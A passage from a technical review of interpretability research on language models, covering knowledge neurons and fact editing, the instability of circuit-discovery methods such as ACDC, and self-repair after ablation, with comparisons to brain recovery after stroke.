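| Components in the set | GPT-2, some off | GPT-2, all off | LLaMA2, some off | LLaMA2, all off |
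|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% | 4.3% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% | 6.4% | 37.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% | 8.4% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% | 9.8% | 29.6% |

The gap between the two drops is wider in GPT-2 at all five sizes, so by this measure the smaller model would be more degenerate.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is

Dai and colleagues supported their choice of neurons partly by editing them. If changing certain neurons changes a fact, it seems natural to conclude that those neurons stored the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

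Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a language model. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces that probability to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the original activity of a few neighbouring MLP layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that restore a large share carry information about the fact.

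Hase and colleagues then edited the facts with ROME, a method that rewrites part of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing locates them. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

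Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so this need not mean that a fact is stored in nearly every layer. All the layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute without removing it. Hase and colleagues compared whole layers and did not use Dai and colleagues' attribution method, but the same caution applies to single neurons. A successful edit shows that a component can control the answer, but the original fact may still be stored elsewhere.

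Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, give examples of edits that changed a model's answers to particular phrases but not to related ones. After they used ROME to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with a reference to Canada. After an edit that made the model's text send people with a toothache to a lawyer, the text still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.

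Niu and colleagues also used the knowledge-neuron method to look for grammar. In BERT they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". Switching off the second lowered the probability of plural words such as "several" and "various", but also of "scattered", which is not plural but often precedes plural nouns. Switching off these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

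They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use and not knowledge. This partly depends on what counts as knowledge, since patterns of word use could be enough if knowledge only means completing a prompt correctly. The grammar results show that the method finds similar neurons for things that are not facts, and that these neurons rarely determine the answer by themselves, but the results do not show that facts lack neurons of their own.

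Hase and colleagues suggested that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help in changing its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree on this point, blaming the focus on MLP layers alone. They say researchers should study the whole circuit behind an answer, including attention.

### Different wordings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact use the same knowledge neurons, and filtered out neurons that did not fit this assumption. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, tested the assumption. It gave each fact a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for at least two wordings divided by the number found for any wording. If three wordings give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, only one of the eight neurons appears twice, so the score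 is 0.125.

With a fixed threshold, three localisation methods all classified the same 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b as inconsistent, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 42% in GPT-2. Even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3 had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19. However, all three methods are variants of the same gradient technique and may share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

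Erasing facts in LLaMA3 gave further support. When the researchers set the neurons for one wording of a fact to zero, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts but only 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 105%. Erasing only the neurons that were strongly and consistently active across wordings gave a score of 0.30 and raised perplexity by only 9%.

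Here a fact might be in several places in another sense, because different neurons support the same answer under different conditions, which resembles degeneracy. But for inconsistent facts, suppressing the neurons for other wordings affected the answer much less than suppressing the neurons for the wording in use. So having several sets of neurons for a fact does not mean that any one wording has a spare set. *Knowledge Localization* blurs the difference between degeneracy and redundancy by describing degenerate neurons as "redundantly encoding" a fact.

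Attention seems to help determine which set is active. When the researchers weakened the strongest attention connections for a question, that question's knowledge neurons became less active, while other neurons changed little. The paper still uses neurons as its unit of analysis because they are natural parts of the model and make claims easier to check.

### From neurons to features

Work on individual neurons continued in 2025. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, for example, extended the search to models that process images as well as text. Chen, Cao and colleagues, whose group also produced the degenerate-neuron papers, argued for studying features instead. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), they compared neurons with features in Google's Gemma-2 models. The smaller of the two models has about 240,000 MLP neurons and was trained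 on roughly 2 trillion tokens, so many of its neurons probably have to help store several facts.

They found features using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activity from a longer list of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original activity, and researchers treat it as a feature. To ablate a feature, they set its unit to zero, reconstruct the activity, and put the result back into the model.

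Ablating the single most active feature in the residual stream after an MLP lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of ablating the top neuron. With larger sets, the drop was about 85% for these features and a little over half that for neurons. Part of this difference may arise because the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so removing one feature can remove the contributions of many neurons and attention heads. Features taken from the MLP neurons themselves do not have this advantage, but their effect was only about a tenth smaller. Imperfect reconstruction could also account for some of the drop.

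The most relevant test for the problem of wording used 1,500 invented pieces of private information, such as a person's social security number, each worded in six ways. The researchers taught these to the models and then tried to erase them. Erasure based on features carried over to other wordings about 70% of the time, against about 25% for neurons, and did less damage to unrelated facts. This suggests that different wordings of a fact may share features even when they share few neurons. However, using features requires a separately trained network, and the researchers describe their method of translating features back into changes to the model's weights as suboptimal.

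Features also offer another explanation of the earlier results. If a feature is spread over many neurons, removing a few of them weakens it slightly, while removing all of them destroys it. Several groups of neurons could then look like separate stores of a fact when they are really parts of one representation. *The Knowledge Microscope* does not repeat the degeneracy tests with features, but researchers could do so by suppressing each of a fact's components in turn and recording which features weaken. If the same feature weakened each time, the components would be parts of a single representation. If different features weakened, and each could produce the right answer without the others, that would be much better evidence that the model stores the fact in several places.

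## Whether different circuits produce the same behaviour

Niu and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole circuit behind an answer, which is simplest if there is only one. Programs that search for circuits often return different ones for the same task. The model may contain several working mechanisms, as a degenerate system would, or it may have one mechanism that the programs describe in different ways.

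### How a program finds a circuit

The program treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. Even the smallest GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges.

A widely used program called ACDC needs two versions of each prompt, a normal one and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task depends on. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The remaining edges are the circuit. Researchers then check that the circuit can do the task without the other edges, and that the model fails without the circuit.

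The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose either of two edges is enough for the right answer. ACDC tests the first and deletes it because the output hardly changes. The second edge is now essential, so it stays. If ACDC had started with the second edge, it would have kept the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

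Researchers nevertheless tend to speak of "the" circuit for a task, partly because a search returns only one. Common benchmarks encourage this too. Some reward a program for recovering a circuit that researchers built into a model, and others for finding the smallest circuit that works. Many programs also average each edge's importance over all the examples in a dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this assumes the model handles every example the same way.

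### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. Their main task was to copy a word. The prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The words' meanings don't matter, so the experimenters can use rare or common words without changing the task.

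The researchers used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, because the training text is public and they could count how often each word occurs in it. They made four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew on all four bands. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with fresh samples of words each time, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit from the full model left an accuracy of at most 0.44%.

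In the largest model, two circuits for different bands had on average only 37% of their combined edges in common, but two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 39%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search. Someone who ran ACDC once per band might mistake it for evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Between 21% and 27% of the edges for a band appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits' accuracy on another run's test prompts was between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own.

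Makou and colleagues then tested the edges that appeared in only one condition. They added these to the edges common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band where ACDC had found the edges and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by about one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

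In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. But edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This suggests that each search misses a few useful edges, and not always the same ones. The model's internal activity was also interchangeable between bands. In the four larger models, copying activity from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as copying within a band.

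In the largest model, however, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits for the common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, because the rare-word circuits had more edges. A second task supports their explanation. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Edges specific to one band again transferred well, at 94% to 99%. Even so, a copying circuit that loses 20 points on rarer words cannot fully replace one that handles both.

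Makou and colleagues ran a positive control to check that the tests would not always find circuits interchangeable. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. Six of these showed a double dissociation, in which removing attention heads impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, while removing MLPs did the reverse. In these six models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

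The transfer test could still miss a small difference. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own frequency band. It found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points. These disappeared when zeros replaced the corrupted activity, but the larger models could barely do the task under that condition. When average activity was used instead, the gap was 5 to 7 points in the three largest models, though not statistically significant. Some specialisation by frequency therefore remains possible.

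ACDC also keeps or deletes each edge at all prompt positions together, and it treats each head or MLP block as a unit. The bands could therefore use different positions or features without this appearing in the circuits.

When testing a circuit, many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including connections that the search deleted. These extra connections can make an incomplete circuit appear complete. Under this looser test, the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions was 22 to 85 points higher, depending on the model.

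### Circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for different circuits. In most of their experiments, they used gradient descent to learn which edges to switch off. Switched-off edges contribute zero, so the remaining edges, which form the circuit, have to work without them. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

One task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". In GPT-2 the search found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Pairs of circuits for grammar and Python documentation tasks overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%. The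 circuits differed more in their edges than in their nodes. A and B shared 64% of their combined nodes, but random sets of the same size would share about 54%, because each circuit used over two-thirds of all the nodes.

Over 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 928 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, and those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues take the shrinking overlap as evidence that the task has no single mechanism, but the accuracy of the shared edges looks much more like evidence of a common core.

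They reduced this core to three edges, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. The path alone scored 86.7%. Searches that could not use these three edges found no circuit above 80% for the whole task, but they did find good circuits for each of its two sentence patterns separately. (The patterns differ in which name comes first.)

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges cannot simply be spare copies of one another, although the pattern resembles that of backups, because they are successive links in one path and cutting any one of them breaks it. The second cut must also do more than remove information, because the model then chooses the wrong name more often than it would by guessing between the two.

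### When the theorem applies

Chen, Jin and colleagues also prove that low-overlap circuits exist under certain conditions. They assume that every edge adds its output to the residual stream, that a deleted edge adds zero, that the model has no normalisation, and that a circuit's effect on the model's scores is approximately the sum of its edges' separate effects. The full model's top answer must also score at least γ higher than any other answer on every prompt, and running only the circuit must shift each score by less than γ/2. The top answer then stays the same, because its score falls by less than γ/2 and any other answer's score rises by less than γ/2.

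The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Each circuit has a list of D numbers, which are its effects on the relevant scores for all the prompts. Divide the range of each number into intervals of width δ, and let K be the number of possible combinations of intervals. Let V be the number of circuits that overlap too much with any given circuit. If

(number of possible circuits) / K > 1 + V

then at least one combination contains two circuits with low overlap and nearly the same effects.

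This condition is hard to satisfy. The proof uses 156 edges for the smallest GPT-2, one for each head and MLP block. These edges can form about 1.75 × 10¹⁵ ten-edge circuits, and any given circuit overlaps by more than half with about 6.1 × 10⁷ of them. If no edge changes a score by more than δ, each number falls into one of 21 intervals. The left side is then 4.3 × 10⁸ when D = 5, which satisfies the condition, but 2.0 × 10⁷ when D = 6, which does not. Even with one number per prompt, the guarantee would cover only five prompts. The graph in the experiments has many more edges and therefore many more possible circuits, but K still grows exponentially with the number of prompts.

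The counting argument also shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong. Their agreement with the full model follows from the assumption that running a circuit shifts the scores by less than γ/2. The theorem is a reason to expect more than one circuit, but the evidence that GPT-2 has more than one comes from the searches.

### Components, neurons and features

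Whether a circuit looks unique also depends on what it is made of. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. They defined each task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its examples.

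| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of a typical example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

They tested necessity by comparing the effect of removing each circuit with that of removing a random set of the same size and type. At both levels, removing the task's circuit usually had a larger effect, except for Boolean logic at both levels and indirect object identification at the level of neurons. In Gemma-2-2B they also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which were about as specific and necessary as neurons but only slightly more consistent. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, features carried over well between wordings of a fact, but that advantage may not extend to whole circuits.

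Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent largely because different tasks use the same components. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56%. At least some of the variety among circuits must therefore come from the method used to find them.

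### Real alternatives or arbitrary choices

Makou and colleagues interpret the variety differently from Chen, Jin and colleagues, though Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. Chen, Jin and colleagues think that several mechanisms are active during normal operation. Makou and colleagues conclude that searches are unstable and that a model can have many equally valid circuits. They think real degeneracy in the model is possible, but say that only ablating several circuits could provide specific evidence for it.

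Two searches of a single mechanism can easily find circuits with no edges in common. Suppose 100 edges each add one point to the right answer's lead, and any 30 of them are enough for it to win. One search might return the first 30 edges and another the next 30. Each set works alone, but the model uses all 100 together, and neither set takes over when the other fails.

Joint removal could distinguish these cases. Chen, Jin and colleagues removed circuits A and B from GPT-2 separately, and accuracy fell to about 46% each time, close to chance. This is partly a result of their method, which searches for circuits the model fails without. Still, removing A left 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were a real alternative to A during normal operation, removing A should not have reduced accuracy so much.

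The 96 shared edges may do something essential, or the roughly 30,000 edges outside both circuits, which are switched off when B runs alone, may push the output towards the wrong name once A is gone. To test these explanations, researchers could remove the 1,062 edges that belong only to A, then those that belong only to B, then both sets, and finally the 96 shared edges alone. Each time, they should measure the right name's lead and compare it with the lead after removing the same number of random edges.

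Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) have already tested the joint removal of attention heads on this task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they report that removing three main heads together with their known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects combined. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls this kind of non-additivity the signature of redundancy. It is not sufficient evidence of redundancy by itself, since Sajid and colleagues' simulated lesions also had a greater-than-additive effect.

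| Experiment | Real alternatives | One mechanism, described differently |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the edges unique to A, to B, then to both | Either removal does little; both together destroy the answer | The joint loss is about the sum of the separate losses |
| Remove only the shared edges | The answer survives | The answer is lost if these edges are the mechanism's core |
| Run A and B on new kinds of prompt | They fail on different kinds | They differ no more than repeated runs of one search |

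The last experiment needs the comparison with repeated runs because a search may omit edges that matter only for the new prompts. The closest evidence is from Rai and colleagues, who varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. One-way transfer may mean only that one circuit contains most of the other, as Makou and colleagues suggest for rare and common words. The seven failures are better evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for variants of the same task.

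Rai and colleagues also found that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit using a mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, while a circuit found for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. So counting circuits can underestimate the number of mechanisms as well as overestimate it. Two separate mechanisms also need not be interchangeable. A model that uses one for active sentences and another for passive ones may have no backup for either.

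## Compensation after part of a model is removed

After an injury, a brain can reorganise its surviving tissue. *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke* describes an experiment on squirrel monkeys in which researchers destroyed about 30% of the area of motor cortex that controls the fingers. The monkeys recovered without special training, but a month later the finger area in the damaged hemisphere had shrunk by more than half, and the areas for the elbow and shoulder had grown. After four months the finger area was still 25% smaller than before. Training that forced the monkeys to use the affected hand prevented the shrinkage, but not if it began a month after the injury.

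Other areas can also take over a lost function. *Influence of Inflammation on Poststroke Plasticity* reports an experiment in which a stroke damaged the area of rats' cortex that responds to the whiskers. Two months later, three undamaged areas responded to the whiskers, including those for the front and hind paws, and the rats had fully recovered on a test of crossing gaps. Such recovery partly involves physical growth. According to *The Implications of Microglial Regulation in Neuroplasticity-Dependent Stroke Recovery*, nerve fibres begin to sprout near the damage within a week and are clearly detectable after a month.

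A transformer's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so the model cannot relearn what it lost. Yet when researchers remove one component, later components often change what they add to the residual stream, and the output degrades less than expected. Researchers call this self-repair, and it happens within a single forward pass, the run through the layers that produces the next token.

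### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla type on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can change their outputs in response. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers that rely on the ablated one should also do worse.

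The later layers made up for part of the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 raised the contribution of attention layer 20 and left most other attention layers almost unchanged. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, which they called erasure, and that these layers lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations in the middle of the model, the increased attention contribution and reduced erasure together offset about 70% of the loss.

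Researchers who had found "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which discourages it from relying on any one of them. But the DeepMind model was trained without dropout and still compensated for lost layers, so dropout cannot be necessary for the effect. A model in normal use never loses a layer, so the ability to cope with such a loss looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would reward networks that can manage without them.

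### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 points to the right token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

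Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of it involved no response from any other component. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that helps to predict the right token usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it therefore makes the stream smaller, and normalisation magnifies whatever is left. If S′ is the new size,

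change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling has offset more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide because the ratios are so noisy.

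Another part of the compensation came from neurons that oppose the head. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron reads its output and subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3. A few such neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

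Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanistic explanation. They also discussed a more speculative idea, "iterative inference", in which each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. If an early head fails to do a job, the signal that the job needs doing stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability may respond to it. This idea fits one of their experiments, in which the backup heads in GPT-2 Small began to do the main heads' job when given the stream that the main heads normally read. It fits less well with the finding that the heads that continue repeated patterns do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

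### Treating an ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation has a single explanation after all. An ordinary ablation compares a component's normal activity with only one substitute value, so it cannot show whether a later unit switches on when the signal disappears or responds in proportion to how much of the signal is missing. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps.

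They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's activity with its activity on the partner statement cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 53% to 57%.

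Let a be a core neuron's activity on a statement, a′ its activity on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. If an experimenter fixes the activity at some value v, the dose λ is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The intact model has a dose of 1. At a dose of 0, the neuron carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later unit contributes at each dose. They replaced the unit's activity with its activity on the partner statement, where they had applied the mirror image of the same change to the core, and recorded how far the right answer's lead fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer, and a negative one opposes it. Their proposed law is

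contribution = b + gλ

where b is a constant and g is the unit's gain. They call a unit with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

For example, one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B promotes the word "false". For true statements, its b is −0.404 and its g is −0.399. In the intact model the law therefore gives a contribution of −0.404 − 0.399 = −0.803, so the neuron reduces the right answer's lead by about 0.8 points. At a dose of 0 the contribution is −0.404. An ordinary ablation study would count the 0.4 points regained as repair, even though the neuron still reduces the lead by about half as much as before.

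| Dose | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| −5 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.44 |

Doses below −1 give the core a stronger opposite signal than the statements produce. At these doses, the response eventually levels off, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

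### How well the law fits

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which units to test, looking for ones that promote or suppress words connected with truth or falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Of the 13 without a reliable gain, six narrowly missed the cut-off. Because the researchers selected units this way, the proportion of counterweights may be quite different among a model's other units.

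Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses (held-out R²). A unit that switched on at a threshold would have stayed flat and then risen, so this is evidence against a sudden switch. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because a curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the line's error on the measure they used. They say the test shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth shapes.

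The gains also seem to be properties of the trained network. A later unit's gain tended to be larger when its input weights more closely matched a core neuron's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, the match predicted the size of the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well. The most prominent counterweights responded the same way in versions of the models without instruction training, so instruction training did not create them.

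GPT-2 Small was tested on a different task, completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The core was two "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. A copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of whatever name the model is about to predict, had by far the largest gain, −0.886. The other six gains add up to less than half of that, and earlier researchers had labelled five of those six heads backups. Of the three heads that did not follow the law, two hardly responded, and the third had a curved response that became nearly straight once the experimenters also controlled the copy-suppression head.

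These results cover two narrow tasks, each at a single answer position, and the second involves only ten heads. The second result is also somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, two of the heads no longer had a significant gain, and a head that the core cannot influence appeared to have one.

Ahmad and colleagues also disagree with Rushing and Nanda about normalisation. They checked one prominent counterweight per model in three of the four models and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution, far below the earlier figure of 30%. Normalisation also cannot explain why these units switched from opposition to support at strong reversed doses, because rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number and so keeps its sign.

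But the two percentages measure different things. Rushing and Nanda's is a share of what the ablated head contributed, while the newer one is a share of the change in a single later unit. In the earlier example, a 2% rescaling adds 0.3 points to a score of 15, but it would change a contribution of −0.8 by only 0.016. The interventions also differ, because deleting a component usually shrinks the stream, while replacing its signal with the opposite one does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters for deletion and say that their check does not apply to that case, so both findings could be right.

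### Released or recruited

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that units that seem to repair a model already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than recruiting anything. This fits the Mistral neuron well, but a negative gain does not always mean that a unit was opposing the answer. A unit with b = 0.1 and g = −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 at a dose of 0. It fits the law exactly but also looks like a dormant backup. Another Mistral neuron is close to this case. Averaged over true and false statements, its fitted line gives a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at a dose of 0.

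The law is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden switch than against backups. Ahmad and colleagues also say they cannot rule out units that have no gain in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as dormant. Ablating the three main name mover heads lowered the right name's lead by only 0.28, from 2.57, because other heads compensated. When they also held the compensating heads at their normal output, the lead fell sharply. This shows that the change in those heads matters, but not whether they had been lowering the right name's lead or were inactive before the ablation.

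A made-up example shows which experiments could distinguish a counterweight from a backup. In both versions, the right answer starts with a lead of 7 points, and a main component supplies 5 of them. In the first version, the rest of the model supplies 4, and a counterweight subtracts 2 only while the main component's signal is present. In the second, the rest of the model supplies 2, and a backup supplies another 2 only after the main component is removed.

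| Experiment | Lead with a counterweight | Lead with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 7 | 7 |
| Main component removed | 4 | 4 |
| Main component removed, second unit held at its normal output | 2 | 2 |
| Second unit removed | 9 | 7 |
| Both removed | 4 | 2 |

The first three experiments give the same result in both versions, which differ only when the second unit is removed. If that unit is a counterweight, removing it increases the lead, and removing it along with the main component does no more damage than removing the main component alone.

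The counterweight version also has a greater-than-additive effect, even though it has no spare parts. The separate losses of 3 and −2 add up to 1, but the joint loss is 3.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the compensation on the name task comes from release. It divided the compensation into weaker copy suppression, changes in all other components, and normalisation. Ablating the ten most important heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 points of compensation. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 points, the other components 0.51, and normalisation about 0.14. Known suppressors therefore explain only about a third of the compensation. Some of the other components could still be counterweights, because the study did not test how each one responds to a gradual change in the signal.

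The amount of repair also depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablations that removed 0.5 points of direct contribution from each. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 points, so its lead ended slightly higher than before, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that copy suppression normally subtracts 1.1 points in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, which leaves much less suppression to release. The other attention heads also compensated far less in the larger model.

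Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. If this explanation is right, suppression would exist to correct the overshoot, and its release after damage would be a side effect. Suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together during training, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

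On this task, a larger model is not more robust to losing parts. This matters in practice because companies often compress models by storing their weights less precisely. In the 410-million-parameter model, a deliberately crude compression of ten heads removed 1.70 points of their direct contribution but lowered the lead by only 0.54. A larger model might not tolerate the same compression.

### What remains of the repair analogy

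A network with fixed weights has no counterpart to regrowth, retraining or a limited period for recovery. The closest match in the brain to compensation in such a network is probably release from inhibition. After a stroke damages language areas on the left side of the brain, areas on the right often become more active. *Therapies and Challenges in the Post-Stroke Aphasia Rehabilitation Arena* mentions a proposal that this is passive, because the damaged side no longer inhibits the other. It also cites strong evidence that the undamaged side may contribute to recovery. Brain researchers therefore also have to ask whether the extra activity reflects release or recruitment, but in the brain the answer may change over the following months as the tissue reorganises.

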